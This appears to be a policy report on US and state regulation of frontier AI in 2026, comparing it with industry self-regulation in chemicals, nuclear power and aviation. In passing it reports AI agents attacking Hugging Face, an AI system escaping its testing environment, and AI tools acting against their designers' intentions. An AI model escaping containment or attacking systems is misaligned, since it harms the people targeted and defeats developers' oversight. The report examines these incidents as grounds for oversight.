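On 19 November Trahan proposed floor preemption instead, which would spare stricter state laws. New York's 72-hour deadline for incident reports is clearly stricter than a 15-day deadline, but a state law with larger fines and weaker audits would be harder to classify. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that the new version would also require disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement. The full text was still not public at the end of November.

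The bill has not become law. Its sponsors introduced it on 23 July, and the House referred it to two committees the same day. As of September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no further action. By 1 December Trahan was considering going ahead without Obernolte. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the session ends in early January, someone will have to reintroduce it.

In the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's sponsors, calls the situation "a four-alarm fire" and the bill an imperfect first step. Another sponsor, Erin Houchin, cites an AI system that had escaped its developer's testing environment as part of the case for legislation.

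### Chip export controls

The United States also restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China. These controls can limit the size of the models Chinese companies train without affecting how carefully the companies train them.

The effect of export controls depends on the licences that officials grant. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for the technology company Tencent, according to licensing records described by Lau and colleagues. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia later said that it had halted H200 shipments to China. The controls were not the reason the approved chips hadn't shipped, because the government had already allowed the sales.

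Chinese developers could also rent restricted chips in overseas data centres. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued an interim rule to address this. A week later it put seven Southeast Asian companies on its Entity List, which restricts exports to the firms named. One of them, Megaspeed, faced allegations that it had helped supply restricted chips to China. Commerce Department agents had spent months investigating the company before the case passed to the Justice Department in late 2025. The government has taken steps to enforce its controls, but these steps suggest that some restricted chips may have reached China before it acted.

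If the controls have slowed Chinese developers, they may have given American companies more time to be careful. But no American measure in force requires the companies to use that time for safety, and they could use it to extend their lead instead.

### A scorecard of governance documents

In 2026 one analyst tried to measure how well existing instruments cover the risks of AI. The resulting scorecard rates 21 laws, declarations and company policies against 29 kinds of risk, on this scale:

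- 0: the instrument doesn't mention the risk.
- 1: it mentions the risk but contains no working provisions.
- 2: it includes specific requirements or recommended practices.
- 3: it backs its provisions with some means of enforcement.

The average across the 609 combinations was 0.64. The analyst also grouped the risks into eight broad areas, and only 2% of the combined scores reached 3. Nearly all of those scores were for the EU AI Act and the EU's Digital Services Act.

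Company policies covered frontier risks best. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's framework both scored 2.3 for alignment and control and 2.3 for security and conflict, while the EU AI Act scored 1.3 and 0.5. No company policy reached 3 on any risk, because nobody outside the company can enforce it. The policies also barely covered economic harm or the companies' own market power, as expected when companies write their own policies.

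The average of 0.64 is less alarming than it looks because it gives every kind of risk equal weight, including job losses and declining human skills, which a law on catastrophic risk has no reason to cover. A law that dealt with its own subject perfectly, scoring 3 throughout one of the eight areas and zero in the others, would average only about 0.4 if the areas were of equal size.

One person chose the instruments and assigned the scores, so nobody knows how closely a second reader would have agreed. Others can check individual ratings because the excerpts and reasoning are published. But a well-drafted rule and a poor one can get the same score, and the scale measures what documents contain, not what companies do. Anthropic's policy scored high, for example, but the company dropped a burdensome promise before it came due.

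The scorecard also predates the release of Mythos, and therefore predates the June directive, the Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act. The finding that laws cover frontier risks less thoroughly than company policies may therefore be out of date on paper, but the new measures would have to be enforced to change this in practice.

### Whether any measure has been strong

Government testers have examined frontier models before release, California has given company frameworks legal force, and the European Commission can order a recall. The June directive led Anthropic to strengthen a safeguard and share more with officials. It is much harder to show that any of this has lowered catastrophic risk. Of these measures, the directive most clearly changed a product, but the danger it addressed was probably small.

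No measure has clearly met Campos's standard, which is a rule on the scale of forcing developers to isolate their best models during training. The EU AI Act comes closest among laws in force. It requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable models, and a regulator might argue that this includes keeping a model from escaping. But the Act doesn't mention isolation during training, and it generally exempts research and development done before a model reaches the market.

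Chip controls can prevent a training run by denying a company the hardware, but they don't restrict how a company trains once it has enough chips. An emergency order under the proposed FRONTIER Act could be a strong measure because it could stop development or internal use. California's proposed limit on the computing power that companies give to AI systems doing AI research could also be strong, but neither proposal is law.

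OpenAI and Anthropic stopped or delayed training in 2026 without an order from any government. Campos predicted in December 2022 that national policy would have no strong positive effects before 2030, and his prediction has held so far, with more than half of that period over.

A company could create something close to a strong measure under existing laws. For example, if OpenAI wrote into its framework that it would isolate its most capable models during training, SB 53 would require it to do so until it rewrote the framework, and from 2028 an auditor in Illinois could check whether it had complied.

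## How self-regulation has fared in other industries

Older industries that handle dangerous materials have also written their own rules, sometimes with government backing and sometimes without. Researchers have had decades to compare the companies' promises with their actions.

### Chemical companies without sanctions

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. Most people didn't distinguish between chemical companies, so no company could repair its reputation alone. In 1989 the industry's main American trade association started Responsible Care, a programme that all its members had to adopt. According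 to Jennifer Nash, trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public and government see as unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking self-control.

Responsible Care contained more than 100 management practices but set no targets for results, so a company could meet the requirement to keep reducing waste by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent in the findings, signed by its chief executive. One of the association's board members called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association had not expelled any company for falling short and relied on meetings where executives could embarrass laggards.

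King and Lenox tested whether the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme could reduce pollution without formal sanctions. They used the reports of toxic emissions that American factories have had to file with the Environmental Protection Agency since 1987. Their data ran to 1996 and covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms, of which 130 were in the programme in 1990 and 160 by 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each facility's emissions with their estimate of what a facility of its size and type would normally emit.

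Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members of the programme. Members improved no faster than non-members, and in some analyses they improved more slowly. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half, but the faster progress after 1990 came from non-members, while members continued at about their earlier pace. King and Lenox think some companies used membership to hide poor performance, because they could point to the same code as everyone else.

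The finding that members did worse is shaky. It lost statistical significance when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, and members may have reported their emissions more honestly than non-members. The safer conclusion is that the programme did not visibly reduce routine pollution. Accidents were too rare to measure, so the study could not show whether the programme's safety code made another Bhopal less likely.

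*Policing Pollution* (Cunningham, 1994) pointed to collective action problems in Responsible Care, where each company gains from a better reputation for the industry whether or not it does any of the work. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) later added that bad performers may join to hide their poor performance and that members may slack off when nobody can check.

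Good practices can fail to spread even when they save money. The Cato Institute's *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* describes a project between the chemical company Dow and an environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council. The project cut toxic emissions by 37% and saved Dow $5.6 million a year. The group then approached 65 other firms, but none accepted. This casts some doubt on Amodei's hope that AI companies will copy each other's good practices, though Dow's rivals weren't under pressure from losing recruits to Dow.

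By 2002 the trade association had replaced the codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification, according to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* says that King and Lenox's research directly helped improve the programme. It also says that more effective programmes tend to involve impartial checks on members and pressure from activists or the threat of regulation.

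### Nuclear operators with a regulator behind them

In March 1979 a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. On the advice of a panel appointed by President Carter, the American nuclear industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect its plants. By 2011 INPO was inspecting 104 reactors, run by 26 utilities, every 24 months, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*. Some of the inspectors work at other nuclear plants. Scientific American's *Safety First* explains that they can spot flaws a plant's own staff have overlooked and spread good practice from one plant to the next.

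Rees's 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other* credits the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) with much of the improvement in nuclear safety after the Three Mile Island accident. Drawing on well over 100 interviews, Rees describes safety before the accident as appalling. The title refers to the plant operators, who were hostages of each other because an accident at the worst plant could have turned the public against all of them. A description of INPO published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission likewise states that the industry supports INPO because it recognizes that any one utility's actions affect all the others.

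An accident at one chemical company could hurt the others too, but that didn't make Responsible Care work. King and Lenox suggest that the NRC made the difference in nuclear power, because it could order a plant to shut down. INPO rarely had to turn to the NRC, which Rees called a "gorilla in the closet". It twice gave the NRC an assessment of a plant, and in one of these cases the NRC closed the plant. The nuclear industry also had fewer operators than the chemical industry had companies, and government regulation limited competition between nuclear operators, so one that spent more on safety was less likely to lose business to a careless one.

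INPO is therefore a better example of state-backed self-regulation than of companies managing alone. It is hard to say how much of the improvement INPO caused, because it inspected every nuclear power plant in the country, leaving none for comparison. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* gives much of the credit for nuclear safety culture to protesters who learned enough engineering to challenge individual plants, and to the public scrutiny that followed the accident. Others doubted how far safety had improved. Project on Government Oversight's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who* (1996) accused the NRC of leaving some "high priority" safety issues open for nearly 20 years.

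### Which facilities kept their promises

The EPA reduces penalties for companies that find, report and correct their own violations. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) used data on American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003 to study under what conditions facilities that had promised to police themselves later complied better with the law.

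Facilities were more likely to keep the promise if regulators were watching them and their competitors closely, and less likely if they had made it under an explicit threat of sanctions or had a poor compliance record. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can be useful but cannot replace ordinary enforcement.

One possible explanation for why surveillance helped and threats did not is that a company facing a penalty will promise whatever satisfies the regulator, while a company that comes forward unprompted probably meant to improve anyway. If so, the result partly reflects which companies make promises and doesn't show that threats are useless. Jodi Short also sees a role for activists, who she told Ruvinsky in *Virtue or Else* can provide "another set of eyeballs".

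Toffel and Short, in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, studied abnormal events, similar to accidents, that released toxic pollution. These became less common at facilities that had committed to police themselves, but only where past compliance had been good. Regulators also scrutinised the self-policing facilities less, which frees inspectors to visit worse ones. But if facilities keep their promises partly because someone is watching, regulators who relax as soon as a company makes a promise may undo the benefit. Innes and Sam (2008) include less frequent inspection among companies' possible motives for cutting pollution voluntarily, along with avoiding lawsuits and encouraging stricter standards that would cost rivals more.

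Regulators don't choose which facilities to monitor at random, so some of these differences may come from the facilities themselves. Still, the pattern fits what happened in chemicals and nuclear power.

### Restraint that forestalls a law

A state can influence companies before it has passed any law, because they may restrain themselves to stop it from passing one. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, model this as a game with three stages:

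1. Firms decide how much to reduce pollution voluntarily.
2. The public sees what they have done and decides whether to pay the cost of campaigning for a law.
3. If there is a campaign, both sides lobby, and the outcome determines how much firms have to reduce pollution.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a campaign would produce a law requiring a reduction of 60 units, each worth 1 to the public, and that organising the campaign would cost the public 20. If firms do nothing, campaigning is worth 60 − 20 = 40, so the public campaigns. If firms have already made a reduction of 40, the law would add only 20, which just covers the cost of the campaign, so the public has no reason to campaign. Firms therefore offer 40 voluntarily and avoid the other 20, as well as the expense of lobbying.

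The voluntary measure is weaker than the law it replaces, but the public gets 40 either way and firms are better off. Maxwell and his colleagues set out conditions under which this holds generally, after accounting for the costs of influencing policy.

The amount firms offer depends on how easily the public can organise. If a campaign cost 50, firms would need to offer only 10, and if it cost more than 60, they would not need to offer anything. Maxwell and colleagues found evidence for this link in data on toxic chemicals. Firms reduced their releases when membership of conservation groups grew, and the researchers took that growth as a sign of a greater threat of regulation. Growing membership might also mean that customers and employees cared more about pollution, so the threat of regulation may not fully explain the reductions.

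The public can lose from this arrangement in several ways. One arises when the campaigners are not the only people at risk. Suppose they receive half the benefit of each unit, and the rest goes to foreigners or people not yet born. The law is then worth 30 to the campaigners and costs them 20, so they would still campaign if firms did nothing. But a voluntary reduction of 20 is now enough to stop them, because the remaining 40 units are worth only 20 to them, which is no more than the law would cost them. Everyone together gets 20 from the voluntary reduction, when the law would have given them 60 − 20 = 40. This case is the most worrying one for AI, because a catastrophe caused by AI would mostly harm people who cannot vote in the country where the developer is based.

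Firms can also break their promises. Suppose they offer 40, the campaign disbands, and public attention moves on, so that restarting the campaign would cost 45. Firms can then cut their effort to 15 without provoking a new one. A law would have been harder to abandon. If the public can't tell real effort from pretense, firms may be able to do even less.

Voluntary measures don't always displace a stronger law, because sometimes no stronger law could pass. Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, argues that when political opposition has ruled out a tax, governments may turn to a weak tool, offering firms some technical help and good publicity for reaching environmental goals. The White House accord of September 2026 could be a similar substitute. It is a small gain if Congress would have passed nothing anyway, but it could be a large loss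 if it makes Congress less likely to act.

### Regulators with legal powers that failed

Government regulation also has a poor record in some industries. In April 2010 an oil well beneath the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig blew out, killing 11 workers and causing the worst offshore spill in American history. A federal agency, the Minerals Management Service, regulated offshore drilling and could stop it. According to the National Academies, a presidential commission found the agency's rules inadequate for deep water. The agency had not assessed all the risks of the procedure for temporarily closing the well, and it had too few people with the expertise to enforce its rules. Officials and companies had relied on the blowout preventer, a device for sealing a well in an emergency, as a fail-safe, although reports over the years had documented problems with it.

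The commission wanted industry self-policing to supplement federal regulation, not replace it. William Reilly, its co-chairman, said that any oil industry version of INPO would be in addition to strong federal regulation, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). Testimony on the commission's findings to the House Natural Resources Committee called for both industry self-policing and a regulator with more technical expertise and political autonomy. Scientific American notes that the American Petroleum Institute both set the oil industry's safety standards and lobbied for the industry.

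Aviation has a stricter system, in which no airline can fly a new type of aircraft until the regulator has certified it. The Federal Aviation Administration certified the Boeing 737 MAX after delegating much of the work to Boeing's own employees. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software that relied on a single sensor repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. In 2021 Boeing admitted in a settlement with prosecutors that two of its technical pilots had deceived the officials who decided how much training pilots would need. The regulator let the aircraft keep flying after the first crash, and grounded it three days after the second, when most other countries had already done so.

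The regulators overseeing Boeing and the oil companies had the power to refuse approval, but they relied on the companies to tell them when to use it. An AI regulator would start out similarly dependent on AI companies. These cases are a reason to give regulators staff and access as well as legal powers. They are a weak argument for having no regulator, because Boeing and the oil companies were no more careful than the law forced them to be.

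### How far the comparison with AI holds

Frontier AI resembles nuclear power in some ways and the chemical industry in others.

| | US chemical companies, 1990s | US nuclear operators after 1979 | Frontier AI developers, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | About 1,500 | 26 utilities by 2011 | Twelve with published safety frameworks |
| Competition | Strong | Limited by regulation | Strong, including from abroad |
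| Government licence | Permits for some pollution | Needed to run a plant | Not needed to train a model |
| What outsiders can measure | Toxic emissions, every year | Results of NRC inspections | Incidents companies disclose, some outside tests |

The small number of AI developers makes self-regulation easier. In the threat-of-regulation example, ten firms could each contribute 4 of the 40 units. If one stopped, the public would gain from campaigning for regulation, so each firm knows its own effort matters. If 1,000 firms each contributed 0.04 units, nobody would notice one dropping out.

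But INPO's approach of having a small group of companies inspect each other doesn't transfer well to AI. Its inspectors came from utilities that mostly weren't competing for the inspected plant's customers. An OpenAI engineer who inspected Anthropic's training would see secrets that are very valuable to OpenAI. Antitrust law is a further obstacle, as it would have been for oil companies. AI developers would therefore do better to use independent inspectors than each other's staff.

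According to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety*, the oil spill commission also thought it mattered that nuclear operators depended entirely on government permission and that the whole industry's reputation depended on its worst performer. AI developers need no licence to train a model, so an industry inspector who found dangerous training in the United States would have no equivalent of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to report it to. AI developers' reputations are also only partly shared. After an accident, some voters may turn against AI in general, but customers can switch from the company that caused it to a rival.

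The pace of AI development is a bigger problem. A nuclear reactor changes little in the 24 months between inspections by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), but Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and a new version in November. An inspector on INPO's schedule would miss several models. Inspectors would have to be present more or less continuously, which is a good argument for embedding evaluators in AI companies.

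Outsiders also lack the kind of data on AI developers that made the chemical study possible. King and Lenox warn that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. California's lawsuit accuses OpenAI of disclosing only a minority of its incidents. Comparing developers by disclosed incidents would measure candour as much as safety, and the most honest company might look the least safe. Regulators can't easily follow Toffel and Short in trusting companies with clean records either, because AI developers' records are short and incomplete.

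The finding I would expect to carry over best, if a report could bet, is about surveillance.

Short and Toffel's findings do not depend on the chemistry of air pollution, and an AI developer has the same reasons as a factory to neglect a promise when nobody is checking. Their result about threats may carry over too. OpenAI offered evaluators "employee-like access" while under heavy pressure over the Hugging Face attack, but then granted much less. This is consistent with their study, though one company's behavior is weak evidence.

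The other industries mostly tightened their rules after a disaster, which they could do because the disaster was limited. The Bhopal gas leak killed thousands of people, but the chemical industry could still reform afterward. There would be no such opportunity if an AI model permanently escaped human control. Three Mile Island is a more hopeful precedent, because it caused no immediate deaths and still frightened the nuclear industry into accepting permanent inspection. The AI break-ins of 2026 could have a similar effect, but so far developers have responded mainly with pauses of a few weeks and evaluators whose access they can withdraw.

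Foreign competition further weakens the comparison with nuclear power. AI developers have to worry about losing customers to foreign models, whereas American nuclear operators didn't have to worry about losing theirs to a reactor in China. A foreign company with no American customers also has little reason to restrain itself to forestall an American law. The threat of regulation can therefore make American developers more careful without having much effect on foreign ones.

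The threat model explains some of domestic developers' behaviour better than the rest. When Zuckerberg cited Meta's own delay while implying that the industry didn't need to slow down together, he was offering voluntary restraint as a substitute for a collective rule, much as the model predicts. OpenAI and Anthropic have asked for binding rules. A company trying only to forestall a law wouldn't do that, though a company might if it expected the law to burden its rivals more. Outsiders can test the model if the prospect of federal legislation fades in 2027, because companies that were acting mainly to avoid it should then start to cut back their evaluators' access and shorten their delays.

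## Whether law can be made in time

The threat of legislation restrains companies only while they think legislators might act on it, and a law helps only if it takes effect before the danger arrives. Campos doubted in 2022 that governments could move fast enough. Legislators have since passed several laws on frontier AI, so we can now measure how long each one took.

### From first proposal to first duty

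The table shows the time from the first public proposal to the date when duties on frontier developers became, or will become, enforceable. The last three rows instead show how quickly companies carried out a promise or responded to an incident.

| Measure | Start | In effect | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties on general-purpose models | Commission's proposal, April 2021 | August 2026 | 5 years 3 months |
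| California's SB 53 | Vetoed predecessor SB 1047, February 2024 | January 2026 | 23 months |
| New York's RAISE Act | Bill introduced, March 2025 | January 2027 | 22 months |
| Illinois's SB 315, first duties | AI text filed, May 2026 | January 2027 | 8 months |
| Illinois's SB 315, frameworks and audits | AI text filed, May 2026 | January 2028 | 20 months |
| OpenAI's agreements with outside assessors | Altman's pledge, September 2026 | November 2026 | 2 months |
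| METR's access to Anthropic | Amodei's pledge, September 2026 | October 2026 | About a month |
| OpenAI's pause in training its most capable models | Agent gains internet access, September 2026 | September 2026 | Days |

The European figure is somewhat unfair, because the 2021 proposal didn't cover general-purpose models and legislators added duties for them during the negotiations. The Act's first bans, on a few uses of AI such as social scoring, applied from February 2025. California's figure includes a failed attempt, the stricter SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024. He signed SB 53 a year later. California took 12 months if the count starts at SB 53's introduction.

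Illinois was much faster because it had laws to copy. SB 315 began in January 2025 as a bill on predatory loans, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois Governor signed Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)* (2026). Its sponsor filed the AI text on 11 May 2026, and both houses passed it within 18 days, with no votes against it in the House (LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, 2026). Capitol News Illinois' *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* describes the bill as functionally the same as the laws in California and New York, apart from the audits. OpenAI and Anthropic testified in support of it.

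The audits drew the most objections. Trade groups called them expensive and subjective, and the Senate's Republican leader complained that nothing in the text would stop his next-door neighbour from being an auditor. Legislators responded by defining who could do the audits and moving the deadline from 2027 to 2028. They passed the bill in under three weeks but gave companies about a year and a half to prepare for its most demanding parts.

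New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, but the governor had until the end of the year to act on it (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*). She signed it on 19 December, on condition that lawmakers amend it. According to the New York Law Journal (2025), pressure from technology companies led her to soften the bill. AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026) reports that the amendments became law in March 2026 and reduced the penalties.

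The table includes only laws that survived, so it makes legislation look quicker and more reliable than it is. Utah's bill failed after the White House opposed it. Colorado passed a broader AI law in 2024 but replaced it with a weaker one in May 2026 while xAI and the Justice Department were suing, according to Broadband Breakfast.

Companies can adopt rules faster than governments can make laws, but company rules are also easier to drop. Anthropic's promise to pause lasted 29 months, from September 2023 to February 2026, only six months longer than California took to make a law.

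### How much time there is

Automating AI research could make progress too fast for any legislature to follow. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. According to The Decoder, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark estimated in May 2026 that the chance of an AI system building its successor without human involvement was about 30% by 2027 and roughly 60% by the end of 2028.

Other forecasters expect much slower progress. In a 2026 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert expected AGI in 2050, assuming it arrives this century. The survey used a demanding definition of AGI, so AI research could be automated well before then. The institute has said that its median expert seems to be substantially underestimating progress.

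If a member of Congress introduced a bill in January 2027, its first duties would apply in September 2027 on Illinois's timetable, in December 2028 on California's, and in April 2032 on the European Union's. Only Illinois's timetable would be early enough if OpenAI meets its target, but all three would leave nearly two decades to spare if the median expert is right.

The law made on this fast timetable was also modest. Illinois copied disclosure rules that the leading companies already supported. Nobody has shown that a legislature can pass a strong measure in eight months, and the companies would probably fight it harder.

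### Scoring the 2022 forecasts

Campos thought a large enough shift in American opinion would probably take more than seven years, until after December 2029. Pew Research Center surveys suggest that much of the shift happened in less than a year. The share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023, and was still 50% in 2025.

By 2026 many people also wanted the government to act. An AP-NORC poll in September found that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing "too fast", according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). In another poll, cited in 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government*, 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI. The midterm elections in November gave Democrats, many of whom had campaigned against the technology industry, control of both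 houses of Congress.

Campos was therefore too pessimistic about how quickly the public would become worried. But he was asking whether opinion would shift enough to produce a strong law, and it hasn't yet. In his comments he also predicted that AI would attract attention and that legislators would then do the least that satisfied voters. The new Congress will be a good test of that prediction.

Campos gave a 70% probability that national policy would have no strong positive effects before 2030, and that forecast is still open. One way to score it is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Campos will score (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if his forecast comes true and (0 − 0.7)² = 0.49 if it doesn't.

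### What voters were worried about

In an NBC exit poll, 23% of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor (Nazzaro and Frazin, *Voters fiercely reject data centers*). Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the combined 56% as voters moved by "AI and data centers". Voters could have given either answer because they were worried about electricity bills or about human extinction.

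Other surveys suggest that the first kind of worry was much more common. In August 2026, 65% of 1,000 Americans surveyed opposed having a data centre in their community. When asked to explain in their own words, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% quality of life and 10% utility costs, while 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI and its industry (Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026)). People in this last group had many different complaints. In a poll cited in Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*, Wisconsin voters ranked data centres below the cost of living, immigration and the economy.

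The concerns are connected, though. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that people who think AI does more harm than good, a majority of voters, also oppose having a data centre nearby. AP says that Americans overwhelmingly want the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control, which is much closer to a concern about catastrophe, but people who agree with that in a survey may not vote on it.

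Congress could satisfy many of these voters without reducing catastrophic risk. Chuck Schumer, the Democrats' leader in the Senate, has named energy costs from data centres as a priority. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that includes protections for electricity customers, according to Crowell & Moring. No bill on frontier safety has shown comparable support. Even Bernie Sanders, who wants to ban superintelligence, mostly cited jobs, privacy, children's mental health and democracy when he described people's worries to McQue (2026) in *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats*.

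### The votes a law would need

According to Lau and colleagues, Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. An ordinary bill needs 60 Senate votes to get past a filibuster, so Democrats would need up to four Republicans. Overriding a presidential veto with every member voting would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so they would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

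President Trump has given them little reason to expect him to sign a bill. In September he called the industry's warnings a "hoax", according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). HeadTopics' *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (2026) reports that he said before the election he would become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost their majority. Sanders still thinks Trump may be open to persuasion because "he changes his mind every day".

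A veto threat also affects what goes into a bill. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, sees it as an opportunity for light-touch regulation. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University suggested to AP that Democrats align their proposals with the White House's March framework, which covers child protection, electricity costs, intellectual property, censorship and education. A bill that kept to those subjects might get signed but would do almost nothing about catastrophic risk.

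Democrats could instead attach AI rules to a bill that Congress has to pass every year, which would make the rules harder to veto. Ed Mills, a policy analyst at Raymond James, raises this option in Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026) and thinks legislation is much more likely than people expect. Supporters would first have to agree on a text, and AP found no consensus on the core ideas or on preemption. Some incoming committee leaders are also lobbying against a special House panel on AI because it would take work from their committees.

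States face fewer of these obstacles. Democrats will hold 30 governorships and have taken full control of six more states, so several could copy Illinois before Congress passes anything.

### Money on both sides

AI companies and investors spent heavily on the midterms, mostly through super PACs, political action committees that can raise unlimited sums. The two largest AI super PAC networks had opposing goals.

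| Network | Aim | Money raised | Midterm spending | Candidates elected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Light federal rules | $125 million | At least $54 million | 41 of 48 |
| Public First | Stricter rules | $80 million | Over $63 million | 10 of 17 |

The fundraising figures come from Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026), and the rest from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026). Leading the Future's donors include the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Half of Public First's money came from Anthropic, so the main campaign fund for stricter rules depends heavily on a company the rules would bind.

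The success rates are weak evidence of which side was more persuasive, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. The contest over Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, is more informative. He lost a Democratic primary in which Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million for him. One race can't show that the money decided the outcome, but other legislators will have noticed that the sponsor of an AI law was targeted and lost.

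The defeat also hurt the winners. It mobilised supporters of AI safety, and Brockman dropped a planned $25 million donation after OpenAI's employees protested. Only 5% of the two networks' direct spending went to contested general-election races, according to an Intercept analysis cited in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026). Open support from the AI industry had probably become a liability.

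Opponents of regulation can still get more for their money than supporters can. They need to stop a bill at only one point, while supporters have to get it through both houses and past the President.

### Investors as the companies' obstacle

Companies can adopt a rule without 60 Senate votes, but they need money from investors, who expect rapid growth at today's valuations. Reuters, citing a source, reported in August that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion, and the company sold shares to the public in November. Bloomberg reported in September that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March.

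If a new model would raise a company's annual revenue from $65 billion to $78 billion, a six-week delay would cost about $1.5 billion in sales and a year's delay $13 billion, not counting customers lost to rivals. This helps explain why companies accept delays of weeks but have never accepted a year-long one. A listed company also sees investors' reactions in its share price every day.

Government faces the same financial pressure. Technology shares fell sharply two days after the election, partly because investors feared that Congress would slow AI development, according to Claims Journal. AP says Trump sees the industry as an engine of the stock market. A measure expensive enough to worry investors is therefore hard to adopt, whether through law or corporate governance.

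### What the summer's incidents produced

People who work on policy often hope that a serious incident will briefly make legislators willing to pass measures they would normally reject. The events of 2026 give this idea mixed support. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and several other incidents came to light over the following weeks. By mid-September, no bill had a critical mass of support, according to Roll Call. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that companies could regulate themselves, and Republican senators didn't discuss AI in depth at their weekly policy lunch.

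By early December, Congress had passed no law on frontier AI safety. The incidents did contribute to pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic, and California sued OpenAI over the attack. House committee leaders asked five companies to report cases of AI tools acting against their designers' intentions. A new bipartisan House caucus plans to investigate future incidents quickly and advise Congress on how to respond.

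The most developed legislation came before the attack. Illinois passed SB 315 in May, and Obernolte and Trahan had published their draft by 4 June, according to Roll Call. The attack gave sponsors of the FRONTIER Act a better argument for their existing bill, but it didn't win over the President or settle the dispute about state laws.

This is a limited test, since the attack killed nobody and happened close to an election. Mills thinks a crisis could build enough support to overcome presidential opposition. That may be true of a disaster with many deaths, but relying on one means accepting the harm that the plan is meant to prevent.

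A scandal at the chipmaker Nvidia moved Congress faster. In late October, The New York Times reported that US officials suspected a former executive of one of Nvidia's customers of being a Chinese intelligence asset. Within about a month, Johnson and the Democratic leader in the House both supported adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill, according to Lau and colleagues. Concern about China already united many members of both parties. Members also had several chip bills to draw on, and the defence bill, which Congress had to pass, was about to come up.

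### Why the text has to be ready

Suppose an incident holds Congress's attention for 120 days, and legislators need 90 days to draft and negotiate a bill and 60 more to pass it. If they start drafting after the incident, they finish 30 days too late. If the bill is already drafted and negotiated, they have 60 days to spare for a filibuster or a fight over preemption.

Legislators in a hurry will probably use whatever text is available, so people who draft early can also influence how strong the law is. Several bills already contain powers that Congress could enact after a serious incident. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran's bill would require a "kill switch" for powerful models and let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal's bill would have the Energy Department test advanced AI for risks including loss of control. The FRONTIER Act would allow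 emergency orders to stop training, and Sanders and Casar's bill would pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to oversee it.

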